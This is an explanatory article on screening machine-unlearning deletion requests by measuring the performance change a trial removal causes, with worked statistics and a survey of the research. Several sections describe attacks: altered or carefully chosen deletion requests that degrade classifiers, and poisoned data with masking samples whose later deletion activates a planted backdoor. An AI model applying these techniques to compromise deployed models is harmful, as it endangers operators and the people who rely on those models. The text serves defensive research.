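# Screening machine-unlearning requests by the change in model performance they would cause

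## Deletion requests and how they can harm a model

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain records. According to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026), Cao and Yang coined the word "unlearning" in 2015, and most early work on it responded to laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data. Deleting a file does not undo what a model has already learned from it, so researchers began looking for ways to remove the data's influence from the model as well.

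Suppose a company runs a model that sorts photographs of skin marks into harmless and suspicious ones, trained on 50,000 labelled photographs from many clinics. One clinic (the requester) asks the company (the operator) to remove 400 of them. The clinic may simply be passing on its patients' wishes, but some removals do serious damage, and the operator cannot tell by looking at the 400 photographs how the model will behave without them. One proposed safeguard is to estimate the change in the model's performance before applying a request, and to hold back requests whose effect is unusually large.

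That estimate involves three sets of data. The forget set holds the records requested for deletion, here the 400 photographs. The retain set holds the other 49,600 training records. The held-out set holds labelled examples not used in training, perhaps 5,000 more photographs. The operator measures performance on the held-out set because a model can do well on its training records just by memorising them. If accuracy on the held-out set is 92% before the removal and 89% after it, the performance deviation is 3 percentage points.

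### How operators remove records from a model

The simplest method is to discard the model and train a new one on the retain set. This is exact unlearning, a term that also covers any faster method with the same result. Training involves chance, because the starting weights and the order of the data vary, so two runs on identical data give slightly different models. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) therefore defines a method as exact if it produces each possible model with the same probability as retraining without the deleted record would.

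Retraining a large model for every request takes a lot of computation. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA, an exact method that takes less, as described in *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). The operator splits the training data into separate parts, trains a sub-model on each, and combines their predictions. When a deletion request arrives, the operator retrains only the sub-models whose parts contained the deleted records. With ten parts, deleting one photograph takes about a tenth of the computation of a full retraining, but deleting 400 photographs scattered over all ten parts saves very little. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls SISA's overhead prohibitive for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Cianfarani and Cohen also cite work by Gupta and colleagues showing that SISA's guarantee of exact unlearning fails when requesters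 choose their next deletion after seeing how the model responded to the last one.

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model to imitate retraining. Its best-known formal standard uses two small numbers, ε and δ. For any set R of possible models, the probability that retraining produces a model in R must be at most e^ε times the probability that the unlearning method does, plus δ, and vice versa. When both numbers are zero, the method is exact. Many practical methods lack this guarantee.

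Gradient ascent is one of the simplest unlearning methods. Ordinary training computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's weights would most increase its error on some examples, and moves the weights the opposite way. Gradient ascent moves the weights up the gradient for the forget set, so that the model gets worse on those records. The procedure has no built-in stopping point, and failure on the deleted records is the wrong target because a properly retrained model often classifies them correctly anyway. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a model that never saw a particular record may still have learned from similar ones, and that successful removal takes away only what the model knew because it trained on the forget set. Continuing until the model fails on every deleted photograph therefore removes too much, and may worsen its performance on other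 patients.

Researchers also use "unlearning" for broader aims, such as removing all dangerous knowledge of a subject from a language model. Triantafillou and colleagues would reserve the word for that broader sense and call the removal of particular records "untraining". Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would instead reserve "unlearning" for the removal of a precisely specified forget set and use other names for the rest. Here the word has the narrow sense because a deletion request specifies which records to remove.

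### Three kinds of harmful request

A requester can ask for the removal of data that was never in the training set, or of altered copies of data that was. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) explains how such requests can harm a model. A classifier has a decision boundary, where its answer switches from one category to another, and it is least reliable near that boundary. Deleting specially altered records can shift the boundary towards ordinary records in the retain set, so the model misclassifies more of them. An attacker who knows some of the training data can also shift the boundary so that the model misclassifies inputs the attacker has chosen. The harm occurs only if the operator uses an approximate unlearning method that computes its update from the data the requester submits. An operator that looks up each record in its own files and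 retrains without it does not run this risk, because it removes only original records that were in the training set.

Retraining gives no protection when the records are genuine and the requester has picked them because deleting them harms the model. Cianfarani and Cohen study the worst case, in which a requester uses a fixed number of deletions to raise the model's error as much as possible. The requester's "utility" after t deletions is g(θᵗ) − g(θ⁰), where θ⁰ is the original model, θᵗ is the model after t deletions, and g is the performance measure, here the error rate. Finding the most damaging set of records is computationally intractable in the worst case, so they built requesters that rank records by their Shapley value, a measure of how much each record contributes to performance on average across many possible training sets. In image-classification experiments, these requesters clearly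 did more damage than random deletion. *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility of the same threat in network-security systems, where an attacker might request the removal of harmless data to cause errors.

A deletion request that harms a model can be made in good faith. In one of Cianfarani and Cohen's examples, the members of a romance authors' guild vote to withdraw all their novels from a language model's training data. The effect on the model's romance writing could be large, and the members may well have a legal right to make the request. Someone looking only at the data could not distinguish the guild from a saboteur who picked the same books.

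In the most indirect kind of attack, the attacker contributes two kinds of training data long before making a deletion request. Poisoned records plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger, such as a small sticker in the corner of a photograph. Masking samples (also called mitigation or camouflage samples) keep the backdoor inactive while they remain in the training data, so the operator tests the model and finds nothing wrong. Later the attacker asks for the masking samples to be deleted, which leaves what is in effect a model trained on clean data plus poison, with the backdoor active. Exact retraining does not prevent this either, because it produces the model the attacker wanted. Researchers measure the outcome by the attack success rate, the share of targeted or triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's intended result. Accuracy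 on ordinary held-out examples may hardly change, because none of them contains the trigger.

Liu and colleagues' survey of threats classifies these attacks by whether the attacker prepares them in advance. A *direct* unlearning attack happens entirely at the time of the request, while a *preconditioned* attack depends on training data that the attacker planted earlier. According to the survey, the data submitted in a direct attack is not in the original training set, so the operator can catch it by comparing digital fingerprints of the submitted and stored records. This check doesn't work against preconditioned attacks because the submitted records are in the training set.

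The two parts of this account are not entirely consistent. Someone who requests the deletion of genuine, valuable records has prepared nothing, so the attack is direct by the survey's definition, yet every record would pass the fingerprint test. For an operator, it is more useful to classify attacks by whether the records are genuine. Genuine records may look ordinary, which leaves the operator to examine the effect of removing them. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) makes the related point that, for language models, auditing the submitted forget set may not be enough to rule out stealthy attacks.

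### From request to decision

In a full check, the operator first confirms that each record in the forget set matches one the model was trained on. It then estimates how losing those records would affect the model. The most direct way is a trial removal, in which the operator unlearns the records on a copy of the model and tests the copy before anything reaches users. Next, the operator compares the change in performance with a threshold. Two training runs on identical data already differ slightly, so the threshold has to be above that ordinary variation, or the check will flag noise.

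If the change in performance is below the threshold, the operator releases the changed model. If it is above the threshold, the operator might refuse the request, pass it to a person for review or apply only part of it. Liu and colleagues report that one group of researchers would compare performance on clean data with performance on the suspected masking samples and deny the request if the gap is too wide, while another would remove only the suspicious records from the request and delete the rest.

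The choice of measure matters as much as the threshold. *How secure is forgetting?* (Shafi K.P., Nicolazzo and colleagues) defines "accuracy drop" as the absolute difference between accuracy before and after removal, divided by accuracy before. For the skin-mark model, that gives 3/92, or about 3.3%. Because the formula ignores the sign, a removal that *raised* accuracy from 89% to 92% would also get a high score. That could easily happen if the clinic had mislabelled its photographs and was right to withdraw them.

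Two figures measure how well such a check separates harmful requests from honest ones. The false positive rate is the share of honest requests that it flags. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose five honest requests lower accuracy by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.2 points, and two harmful ones lower it by 0.4 and 2.0. The 2.0-point request lowers accuracy more than all five honest requests, and the 0.4-point request more than three of them. The harmful request therefore ranks higher in eight of the ten possible harmful-honest pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.8. A threshold of 1.0 catches one of the two harmful requests and flags one of the five honest ones, a false positive rate of 20%. Lowering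 the threshold to 0.35 catches both harmful requests but doubles the false positive rate to 40%. The AUROC doesn't change with the threshold because it depends only on how the requests are ranked.

When harmful requests are rare, a check with a low false positive rate can still flag mostly honest requests. If 5 requests in 1,000 are harmful, a check that catches four of them and has a false positive rate of 5% also flags about 50 of the 995 honest requests, so more than nine in ten flagged requests are honest.

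Many operators would also have trouble measuring the rate at all. *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a European Data Protection Board report on 764 organisations, covers all erasure requests, not only those that concern AI models. Most of the organisations had received no request in the previous two years, and about 70% received fewer than ten a year. An operator with ten honest requests a year and a false positive rate of 5% would see one false alarm every two years on average, far too few to tune a threshold. The operator would have to rely on simulated requests and assume that real ones resemble them.

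### Unlearning on request in 2026

Few organisations seem to change a trained model because one person asks. In *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, Kota, a senior product manager at Microsoft, writes that privacy teams instead delete the source data wherever it is stored and exclude it from future training runs, but do not retrain models already trained on it. Kota argues that an operator can guarantee and audit this exclusion, whereas unlearning is not yet reliable or verifiable enough to rely on for compliance. Kota acknowledges that no enforcement case has tested this position.

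The published policies of large AI companies fit that description. Anthropic tells users that it will not train future models on a chat they have deleted, but that their data stays in models it has already trained. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* lets people ask to keep personal information out of ChatGPT's responses, subject to case-by-case review, and does not mention altering the model. Anthropic does not link personal data gathered from public websites to particular individuals, and says that this limits its ability to find what relates to one person. Without that data there is no forget set, and a check of the kind described above cannot start.

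Cianfarani and Cohen write that unlearning methods are not yet suitable for large-scale deployment, and Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data* (2026) reaches the same judgement about large production systems. Some AI firms claim that they can remove music from a model after training, but Houghton (2026), in *Can AI Unlearn Music?*, is suspicious of this claim. A controlled Microsoft Research study supports this suspicion. Hughes (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, reports that a model in the study could pass standard tests of forgetting and still reveal the information when researchers changed the questions or used strategic prompts.

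Deletion requests can still do harm when an operator only leaves the data out of future training. If the next training run drops the masking samples but keeps the poison, it will produce the same compromised model as immediate retraining would have. The damage appears later, along with every other change between the two versions, so it may be harder to trace to a request.

A search of research preprints found no documented malicious deletion request against a model in real use, but it did not cover news reports or incident databases, so a case may exist. The attacks listed in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (November 2026) are all research demonstrations. The evidence on harmful requests therefore comes from experiments in which researchers wrote the requests and knew which ones were harmful. Such experiments can show that an attack works, or that a check catches it,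 but not how often an operator should expect attacks.

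## Checking that the requested data was in the training set

Many unlearning methods take a model and a forget set and return a changed model without comparing the forget set with the training data. If the clinic in the skin-mark example submits 400 photographs that the model never saw, gradient ascent will still compute an update from them and apply it. The operator therefore has to confirm that the records were in the training data before measuring the effect of removing them. Comparing records with stored files also usually takes much less computation than a trial removal, so it makes sense to reject false requests at this stage.

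### The damage from altered records

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearn and Burn*, tested what can happen when an operator skips this check. Their attacker is a data owner who contributed some of the training images and knows which unlearning method the operator uses. The attacker asks the operator to unlearn slightly altered versions of genuine training images, with the alterations chosen to increase the model's error on the retain set as much as possible. The attacker has full access to the model, including its weights, in one setting, and can only query it and see its loss, a numerical measure of error, in the other.

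The experiments used two standard image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 tiny images in ten categories, and ImageNet is much larger, with 1,000 categories. Each request covered 10 to 100 images. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent and two variants meant to limit its side effects. One also trains on the retain set, and the other penalises changes in the model's outputs on that set.

After honest requests, the CIFAR-10 model classified 87% to 88% of test images correctly. In the version Huang and colleagues published at ICLR 2025, the attack with full access cut test accuracy to 3.6% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would score 10%, and to 0.4% on ImageNet. With query access, it cut accuracy to 8.5% and 1.3%. All four figures are worst cases, but with full access the average CIFAR-10 result was almost as bad, a drop of 80 to 82 points. The size of the request mattered more on ImageNet.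 Altered sets of ten images lowered accuracy there by an average of 35 points, with wide variation, and sets of 100 lowered it by 88. The two gentler variants of gradient ascent gave no real protection.

The query-access results need more caution. The largest drop in the paper's detailed table is 38 points on CIFAR-10 test images, which would leave accuracy near 50%, not 8.5%. The attacker in this setting also learns what the model's loss on the retain set would be after each candidate request, which few operators would reveal. In a more realistic test, the attacker prepared the images on a separate model trained on the same data. Ten such images still lowered the target model's retain-set accuracy by 48 points on average, but 100 images lowered it by less than 4.

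Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023) had already described a milder attack of this kind in *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024. They call the result over-unlearning, meaning that the model loses more accuracy than it would have lost from unlearning the original records. In their scenario, a developer hands a finished model to a cloud server that holds no training data, partly for privacy reasons. Users upload the data they want removed, and the server unlearns whatever it receives. The attacker sees only the probabilities the model gives for each category, and alters images so that they lie close to the decision boundary.

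On CIFAR-10, the model had an overall accuracy of 79.3% after unlearning 400 unaltered aeroplane images and 73.5% after unlearning altered versions of them. Most of the difference came from aeroplanes, where accuracy was 81.7% in the first case and about 29.5% in the second. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, overall accuracy changed little even when the attack succeeded. Unlearning 200 altered apple images lowered it by only 0.6 points more than unlearning unaltered ones did. In a version of the attack that steered the model towards classifying apples as "sweet pepper", the model recognised only 2 apples, compared with 54 after unlearning unaltered images.

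### Exact and tolerant fingerprints

An operator can store a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file's contents, for every training file. Changing a single pixel produces an unrelated string, so an altered image will not match any stored hash. Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025), in *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, name hash-checking as a safeguard against requests to unlearn data that was not in the training set.

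But honest requesters may not have the exact file either. The clinic may have kept only compressed versions of its photographs, or its software may have converted them to another format. Hu and colleagues warn that a server using hashes would then refuse lawful requests and could face fines under the GDPR. They also object that giving the server hashes of the training data could reveal whose records the developer used.

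To accept such copies, the operator needs a fingerprint that changes only slightly when the image does. Huang and colleagues tested six such schemes. Four use perceptual hashes (average, perceptual, difference and wavelet hashing), which summarise the visible pattern of an image rather than its exact bytes. The fifth, LPIPS, uses a neural network to estimate how similar two images would look to a person. The sixth compares images pixel by pixel, so the operator must keep the images themselves. Under every scheme, the operator rejects a submitted image if it is too far from the stored records.

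The researchers simulated honest requests by re-saving 100 CIFAR images as JPEGs at various quality settings. JPEG compression discards some detail even at its highest setting, and more at lower ones. When the attacker could change the images without limit, most schemes had an AUROC above 0.7, meaning they usually measured altered images as further from the originals than the honest copies were. When the attacker kept the changes small, the AUROC often fell well below 0.5, meaning the altered images usually measured as closer to the originals than the honest copies did. LPIPS went from highly effective to the weakest of the six schemes. Limiting the changes made the attack only slightly less damaging.

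Suppose the operator compares photographs by counting the bits that differ between their 64-bit perceptual hashes. If the clinic's compressed photographs differ from the stored ones by up to six bits and an attacker's altered photographs differ by two, any threshold that accepts all the clinic's photographs also accepts all the attacker's. A threshold of one bit rejects the attacker's photographs but also many of the clinic's. A detector with an AUROC far below 0.5 would normally work if the operator reversed it, but reversing this one would mean rejecting the closest matches, including perfect copies of the original files.

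These results are consistent with the advice to check hashes. An exact hash check rejects altered copies, while the tolerant schemes fail because they must accept changes larger than the attack needs. An operator could require the original file, but people who no longer have it could not get their data removed.

### Unlearning the operator's own copy

To avoid this choice, Huang and colleagues propose that the operator use the submitted image only to find the closest match among its stored training images, and then unlearn the stored image. The clinic can send a heavily compressed photograph and still have the right record removed, and any alterations an attacker makes to an image never reach the unlearning method.

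The operator has to keep its training data to run this search, which creates a privacy risk of its own. It also has to set a maximum distance for a match, because the search will return the closest record even for a photograph unrelated to the training set. A match does not show that the requester has any right to the record. Someone who submits a picture resembling another patient's photograph could get that patient's record removed, so the operator has to check who supplied each record.

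Near-duplicates make the match even less certain. *zkUnlearner*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), points out that a record can still influence the model after the operator removes it if another owner contributed a duplicate. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) calls membership in a training set an "inherently fuzzy concept" and argues that definitions should also cover where data came from and how the developer processed it. If the skin-mark company cropped each photograph and trained on several rotated versions, it needs a record linking every version to the clinic's original.

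Even if the check matches records perfectly, an attacker can still choose *which* genuine records to remove. Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random forget sets of each size from the CIFAR-10 training data and unlearned each one by gradient ascent. The worst set of ten images left the model with an error rate of 30.9% on the retain set, compared with 3.8% for a normal set. Every image was an unaltered training image, so comparing the request with the training data could not have flagged it.

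An attacker would need a way to find such a set, but an honest requester could submit one by chance, since the researchers found theirs by random sampling. Gradient ascent probably causes much of the damage, rather than the loss of ten images out of tens of thousands. When the researchers instead retrained from scratch, using 500 random selections of each size, the choice of records mattered slightly more for large forget sets than for small ones, whereas with gradient ascent it mattered more for small ones.

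Jasiorski and colleagues also found that fully retrained models lost almost no accuracy after random deletions of up to 30% of the training data. They tested this on three image collections, including CIFAR-10. Models using SISA, the exact method that splits the data among several sub-models, lost accuracy steadily as the deletions grew. To repair such losses, the researchers suggest holding some examples back from training and, when a record has to be removed, training on the most similar spare. How well this works varies with the model and the data. The researchers also acknowledge that a sufficiently similar replacement restores some of what the operator has just removed.

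All six of Huang and colleagues' schemes compare images with images, and none measures the model's accuracy after the removal. Testing a copy of the model after a trial removal would have exposed their strongest attacks, which cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 87% to below 10%. It would also have exposed the worst set of ten genuine images, provided that the operator tested the copy on retained data. Hu and colleagues advised the server to monitor the model's performance during deployment, but their server holds a test set, so it could make the same measurement before release.

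### Proving that a record was used

An operator that has deleted its training data, or never had it, cannot look up whether a requested record was in it. One alternative is membership inference, which estimates from a model's behaviour whether a record was in its training set. Models tend to have a lower loss on records they were trained on, so an unusually low loss suggests that the record was in the training set. Hu and colleagues considered this defence and judged it resource-intensive, inaccurate and especially weak on models that perform well on new data.

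Membership inference tests are likely to accept a slightly altered copy of a training image. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) showed that these tests often mistake close neighbours of a training record for the record itself, and a slightly altered copy is such a neighbour.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that a positive result can't be trusted without knowing how often the test would give that result for a model that had *not* trained on the record. Measuring this rate requires training such models, which an outsider cannot do and which would be very expensive for a large system. Testing the method on newer data that the model cannot have seen doesn't solve the problem, because newer data differs from older data in other ways. An operator that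 still has all its training data could in principle retrain to calibrate the test, but it could also just look the record up.

An alternative is for the data owner to plant evidence before the developer collects the data. For example, a news publisher could add a random nine-digit number to each article. The publisher then compares the model's loss on the real number with its loss on every other possible number, and claims that the model was trained on the article only if the real number's loss is among the k lowest. If the model never trained on the article, its ranking of the numbers is independent of the publisher's random choice, so the probability that the real number ranks among the k lowest is at most k divided by the number of possibilities. With a billion possible numbers and k = 1,000, the false positive rate is at most one in a million.

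*RepoMark* (2025) describes a related method for computer code, in which the owner makes two slightly different versions of a file, publishes one at random, and later tests which one the model handles better. Both methods require preparation before the data is collected, so they cannot help a clinic that handed over unmarked photographs years ago. They are also mainly useful to owners who want to accuse a developer of using their data. An operator screening a deletion request needs to know whether the submitted file is the one it used, and a mark that survives small edits could also be present in a file that an attacker has altered.

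Cryptographic commitments suit the operator's problem better. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses a Merkle tree, in which the developer hashes every training record, then hashes the results together in pairs until a single hash, called the root, remains. Anyone who holds the root can check that a record belongs to the set from the hashes along its path up the tree. For the skin-mark company's 50,000 photographs, a proof needs only about 16 hashes. A cloud server with no training data could store the root and require each requester to supply the record and its path. However, a re-encoded photograph would fail the check, because any change to a file changes its cryptographic hash.

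A removal request can identify a record without containing it. In Wang and colleagues' system, data owners commit to their datasets before training. To have records removed, an owner privately sends the trainer their positions in the committed dataset. The trainer retrains without those records and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the computation was correct without revealing the data or the model. Wang and colleagues assume that either side may cheat: owners may submit modified data or request removals to damage the model, and the trainer may secretly keep useful records. Identifying records by position prevents owners from submitting altered copies, but a malicious owner can still choose the records whose removal does the most harm.

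Such proofs remain hard to produce for large models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proofs of training as much harder than proofs that a finished model produced a given output, and says researchers are still formalising and prototyping them. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) present a method that needs less computation. Their software records a fingerprint of the data and the model's weights at every training step, and re-runs a random sample of steps to catch false entries. It produces a certificate that lets a verifier check whether a given sample was used or left out. The researchers tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). For a 2-billion-parameter model whose training they split between processors, the kind of set-up in which the method performs best, checking 1% of the steps lengthened training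 by at most 19%. The practical version assumes that a dishonest trainer cannot tamper with a protected component of the software. Liu and Sharma designed the method to make research claims checkable and did not test it on deletion requests.

A simpler log may be enough when the operator trusts its own records. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, logged the identifiers of the training examples in order, along with the random seeds and other settings. To remove examples, the system deletes their content and replays training from a saved checkpoint, giving their identifiers no weight. On a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the result matched a separately run reference bit for bit after a random 5% deletion. The identifiers can stay in the log after the content is deleted, so the operator can still tell that a record was in the training set. However, logging has to start before training,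 and requests scattered across the data can force an almost complete replay.

For language models, *From Anchors to Supervision* proposes that the requester submit only a minimal description of what to remove, such as a person's name, and that the operator build the forget set from it. This keeps text altered by the requester out of the unlearning process. However, the operator has to decide how much the request covers, and the text it gathers or generates may never have been in the training data.

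## Removing the data from a copy and measuring the change

Once the operator has matched a request to its own training records, it can try removing them to find out how well the model works without them.

### The trial removal, step by step

The operator first chooses a performance measure g for which higher is better, such as accuracy on the held-out set. The check then runs as follows:

1. Copy the model and unlearn the forget set on the copy.
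2. Score the original and the copy on the same held-out set.
3. Compute the performance deviation, d = g(after) − g(before). A negative d means that the model got worse.
4. Pick random sets of training records, each as large as the forget set. Unlearn each one on a fresh copy, with the same method and settings, and compute its deviation.
5. Release the changed copy if d lies within the range that random removals usually produce. Hold the request if d is clearly lower.

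The fourth step is needed because removing almost any data changes a model a little. Suppose that removing the clinic's 400 skin-mark photographs lowers accuracy by 0.6 points. If removing random sets of 400 photographs lowers it by 0.4 to 0.8 points, the effect of removing the clinic's photographs is not unusual. If removing random sets changes it by at most 0.2 points in either direction, the clinic's photographs affect accuracy much more than their number would suggest.

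Ranking the deviations also gives the operator a known false positive rate for requests that are no different from a random selection. Such a request has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring lower than all of 99 random removals, so an operator that holds only requests with the lowest score will hold 1% of such requests. With 19 random removals, the rate is 5%. Honest requests in general may be held more often, because one clinic's photographs tend to resemble each other more than randomly chosen ones do.

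Because d keeps its sign, it distinguishes an improvement from a loss. *Auditable Machine Unlearning for Privacy-Compliant Ransomware Detection* (2026) uses the same signed difference to measure the change in F1-score. For a ransomware detector, the F1-score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of ransomware that the detector catches. The paper also defines a "utility drop", which equals the loss when the score falls and zero when it rises. It uses both figures to evaluate an unlearning method, not to decide whether to accept a request.

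### From spam filters to deletion requests

The idea of judging training data by its measured effect on a model is older than the term "machine unlearning". *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, a 2008 paper by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, studied SpamBayes, a program that learns from labelled emails which words suggest spam. It showed that an attacker could make the filter block legitimate mail by sending emails full of ordinary words, which the filter then learned to treat as signs of spam. When such emails made up 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages.

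Their defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each message before the filter learns from it. The researchers drew 20 emails for training and 50 for testing. They trained one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the suspect message, and compared their mistakes on the 50. They did this five times with fresh samples and rejected the message if it did substantial harm on average. Using so few training emails made the effect of a single message easy to see.

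In this first small experiment, RONI caught every attack email and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack email reduced the number of legitimate emails the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4, so any threshold between those values separated the two groups. But RONI could not identify emails designed to block one particular future message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. Nelson and colleagues explain that the damage from such an attack may not show up on the emails available for testing.

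A later version of RONI set its threshold much as step 4 above does. It measured the impact of 50 randomly chosen messages and rejected any new message whose impact was more than three standard deviations below their median. In a larger trial, it still caught all the attacks that used ordinary words, but it rejected about 3% of harmless messages. It caught between 7% and 25% of the emails aimed at a single future message, depending on how much of that message the attacker had guessed.

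Another weakness is that RONI examines training items one at a time. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) describes an attack called StingRay, which spreads the harm over several items that each do little damage alone. Where RONI finished running, it stopped none of the attacks on a malware detector or on a system that predicts which software flaws attackers will exploit. A variant called tRONI, which measures the effect on the specific input the attacker wants misclassified, prevented 15% of the attacks on the malware detector and 40% on the exploit predictor, but it cut the exploit predictor's overall performance by about a third. Neither version was practical for an image-recognition network, because each would have required training more than 50,000 models for every level of harm inspected. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) points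 out that tRONI also assumes the defender knows which inputs the attacker is targeting.

Trial removal avoids part of this problem because the operator unlearns the whole forget set at once and measures its combined effect. An attacker could still split a harmful removal into several requests that each change performance only slightly. To catch this, the operator can also compare each new version of the model with a much older one and measure the accumulated loss.

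RONI rejects records that make the model worse when added, whereas trial removal holds deletion requests for records that make it worse when removed. Trial removal is therefore most likely to hold requests for the records that help the model most.

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) adapted RONI to federated learning, in which participants train on their own data and send only model updates to a central server. The server discarded updates that substantially increased the combined model's error rate or loss on a validation set. From the results, the researchers concluded that their attacks called for new defences.

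Several researchers have since suggested something similar for deletions. In their survey of threats, Liu and colleagues describe defences that monitor the model during unlearning and stop the process if something looks abnormal. Hu and colleagues similarly advise monitoring a deployed model's performance, but they offered this as a rule of thumb and did not test it. In *Does 'federated unlearning' in AI improve data privacy*, Yazdinejad and Fitz-Gerald (2026) recommend tracking how a model's behaviour changes after a removal and looking for repeated or suspicious requests. They warn that a series of requests could degrade a model slowly enough to escape notice. They report no experiments on these safeguards.

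The survey also mentions a threshold test for masking samples, but the original paper, *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2023), instead examines the submitted records before any unlearning. One of its two detectors measures how unsure the current model is about each record. The score is 1 minus the sum of all the p_c², where p_c is the probability the model gives category c. A prediction split 98% to 2% scores about 0.04, and one split 60% to 40% scores 0.48. Masking samples tend to score higher because they conflict with the poisoned records, which makes them hard for the model to learn.

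With a small sticker-like trigger and a model trained as a single unit, this score separated masking samples from clean ones with an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.96. However, it applies to individual records and involves no trial removal. Zhang and colleagues chose the approach partly because it needs no retraining.

Two limited searches of research preprints found no study that uses trial removal to decide on requests and reports how often it catches harmful requests or stops honest ones, though such a study may exist. Even without that evidence, an operator can calculate how small a change the check should be able to detect.

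### Which kind of performance to measure

Overall accuracy, the obvious choice for g, barely changes when the model gets worse on only a small part of the held-out set. If a class makes up a share w of the held-out examples, and accuracy on that class falls by x points while accuracy on the other classes stays the same, overall accuracy falls by only w × x points.

Overall accuracy can hide a large fall in one class, as Hu and colleagues' attack on apple images shows. The CIFAR-100 test set has 10,000 images, of which 100 are apples. The model recognised 54 of the apples after honest unlearning and 2 after the attack, a difference of 52 points in accuracy on apples but only 0.52 points in overall accuracy. An operator that scored each class separately and looked at the largest fall could hardly miss it.

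But a per-class measure needs its own baseline. The model recognised 71 apples before any unlearning, so the honest removal of 200 apple images had already lowered that number by 17. Those 200 were half of the apple images it had trained on. A random set of 200 images from the whole training set would contain only about two apples, so removing it would be a poor guide to the usual effect of losing 200 apple images. Random sets of 200 apple images would make a fairer comparison.

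Some harms affect groups that span more than one class. The skin-mark model has only two classes, harmless and suspicious, but it may work less well for some patients than for others. Suppose that 250 of the 5,000 held-out photographs show dark skin, and that a removal lowers accuracy on them from 90% to 70%. The model then makes 50 more errors, which lowers overall accuracy by 1 point. To notice where those errors fall, the operator has to measure accuracy on the worst-affected *group*, which requires a record of the relevant characteristic for each photograph.

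The operator could also use the model's loss, which reflects how confident the model is as well as whether its answer is right. A common version is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answer. If that probability falls from 95% to 60%, the answer stays correct, so accuracy does not change, but the loss on that example rises from 0.05 to 0.51. Loss can therefore reveal damage before the model starts making more mistakes. It can also raise a false alarm, because a few confident errors can dominate the average. An example whose correct answer gets a probability of 0.1% has a loss of 6.9, about as much as 135 examples at 95% combined.

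Huang and colleagues distinguish general damage from targeted damage to a subset of examples. To detect targeted damage, the operator can keep a fixed list of inputs on which mistakes would be especially serious, such as photographs of confirmed melanomas, and test the copy on each one. This resembles tRONI, except that the operator has to guess the targets in advance. The test will miss harm to inputs not on the list, including a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the listed inputs.

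Using several measures makes the operator more likely to find harm, but also more likely to raise a false alarm. If the operator tests 100 classes separately, each with a false positive rate of 1%, and the classes vary independently, it will flag about 63% of harmless removals. The operator can instead record only the largest fall in any class for each removal, and compare the request's largest fall with those from the random removals. This brings the overall false positive rate back to the intended 1%.

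### How small a change the check can detect

Suppose a model answers 88% of 10,000 held-out items correctly. Another sample of the same size would give a slightly different figure. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 10,000), or about 0.32 percentage points. If the operator tested the original and the copy on separate samples of this size, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be √2 times as large, or about 0.46 points.

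Testing both versions on the same items is much more precise, because most answers do not change. Let b be the number of items that only the original gets right, and c the number that only the copy gets right. The change in accuracy is then (c − b)/10,000, since items that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If the removal did no real harm, each of the b + c remaining items was equally likely to favor either version, and the standard error of the change is √(b + c)/10,000. When the versions differ in correctness on 200 items, the standard error is √200/10,000, or about 0.14 percentage points.

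The operator can use this standard error to set a threshold. In a normal distribution, 1% of results lie more than 2.33 standard errors below the average, so to flag 1% of harmless removals, the operator can hold requests that lower accuracy by more than 2.33 × 0.14, or about 0.33 points. The operator would hold a request if the copy lost 117 items and gained 83, a fall of 0.34 points, but would pass it if the copy lost 116 and gained 84, a fall of 0.32 points.

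The check can reliably detect only harms larger than the threshold. A removal with a true effect of 0.33 points would cross the threshold only about half the time, because chance is as likely to make the measured drop smaller as larger. For the check to catch a harmful removal 90% of the time, the true effect has to be 1.28 standard errors above the threshold, for a total of 3.61 × 0.14, or about 0.51 points. With separate test samples, the smallest harm detectable at the same rate would be about 1.7 points.

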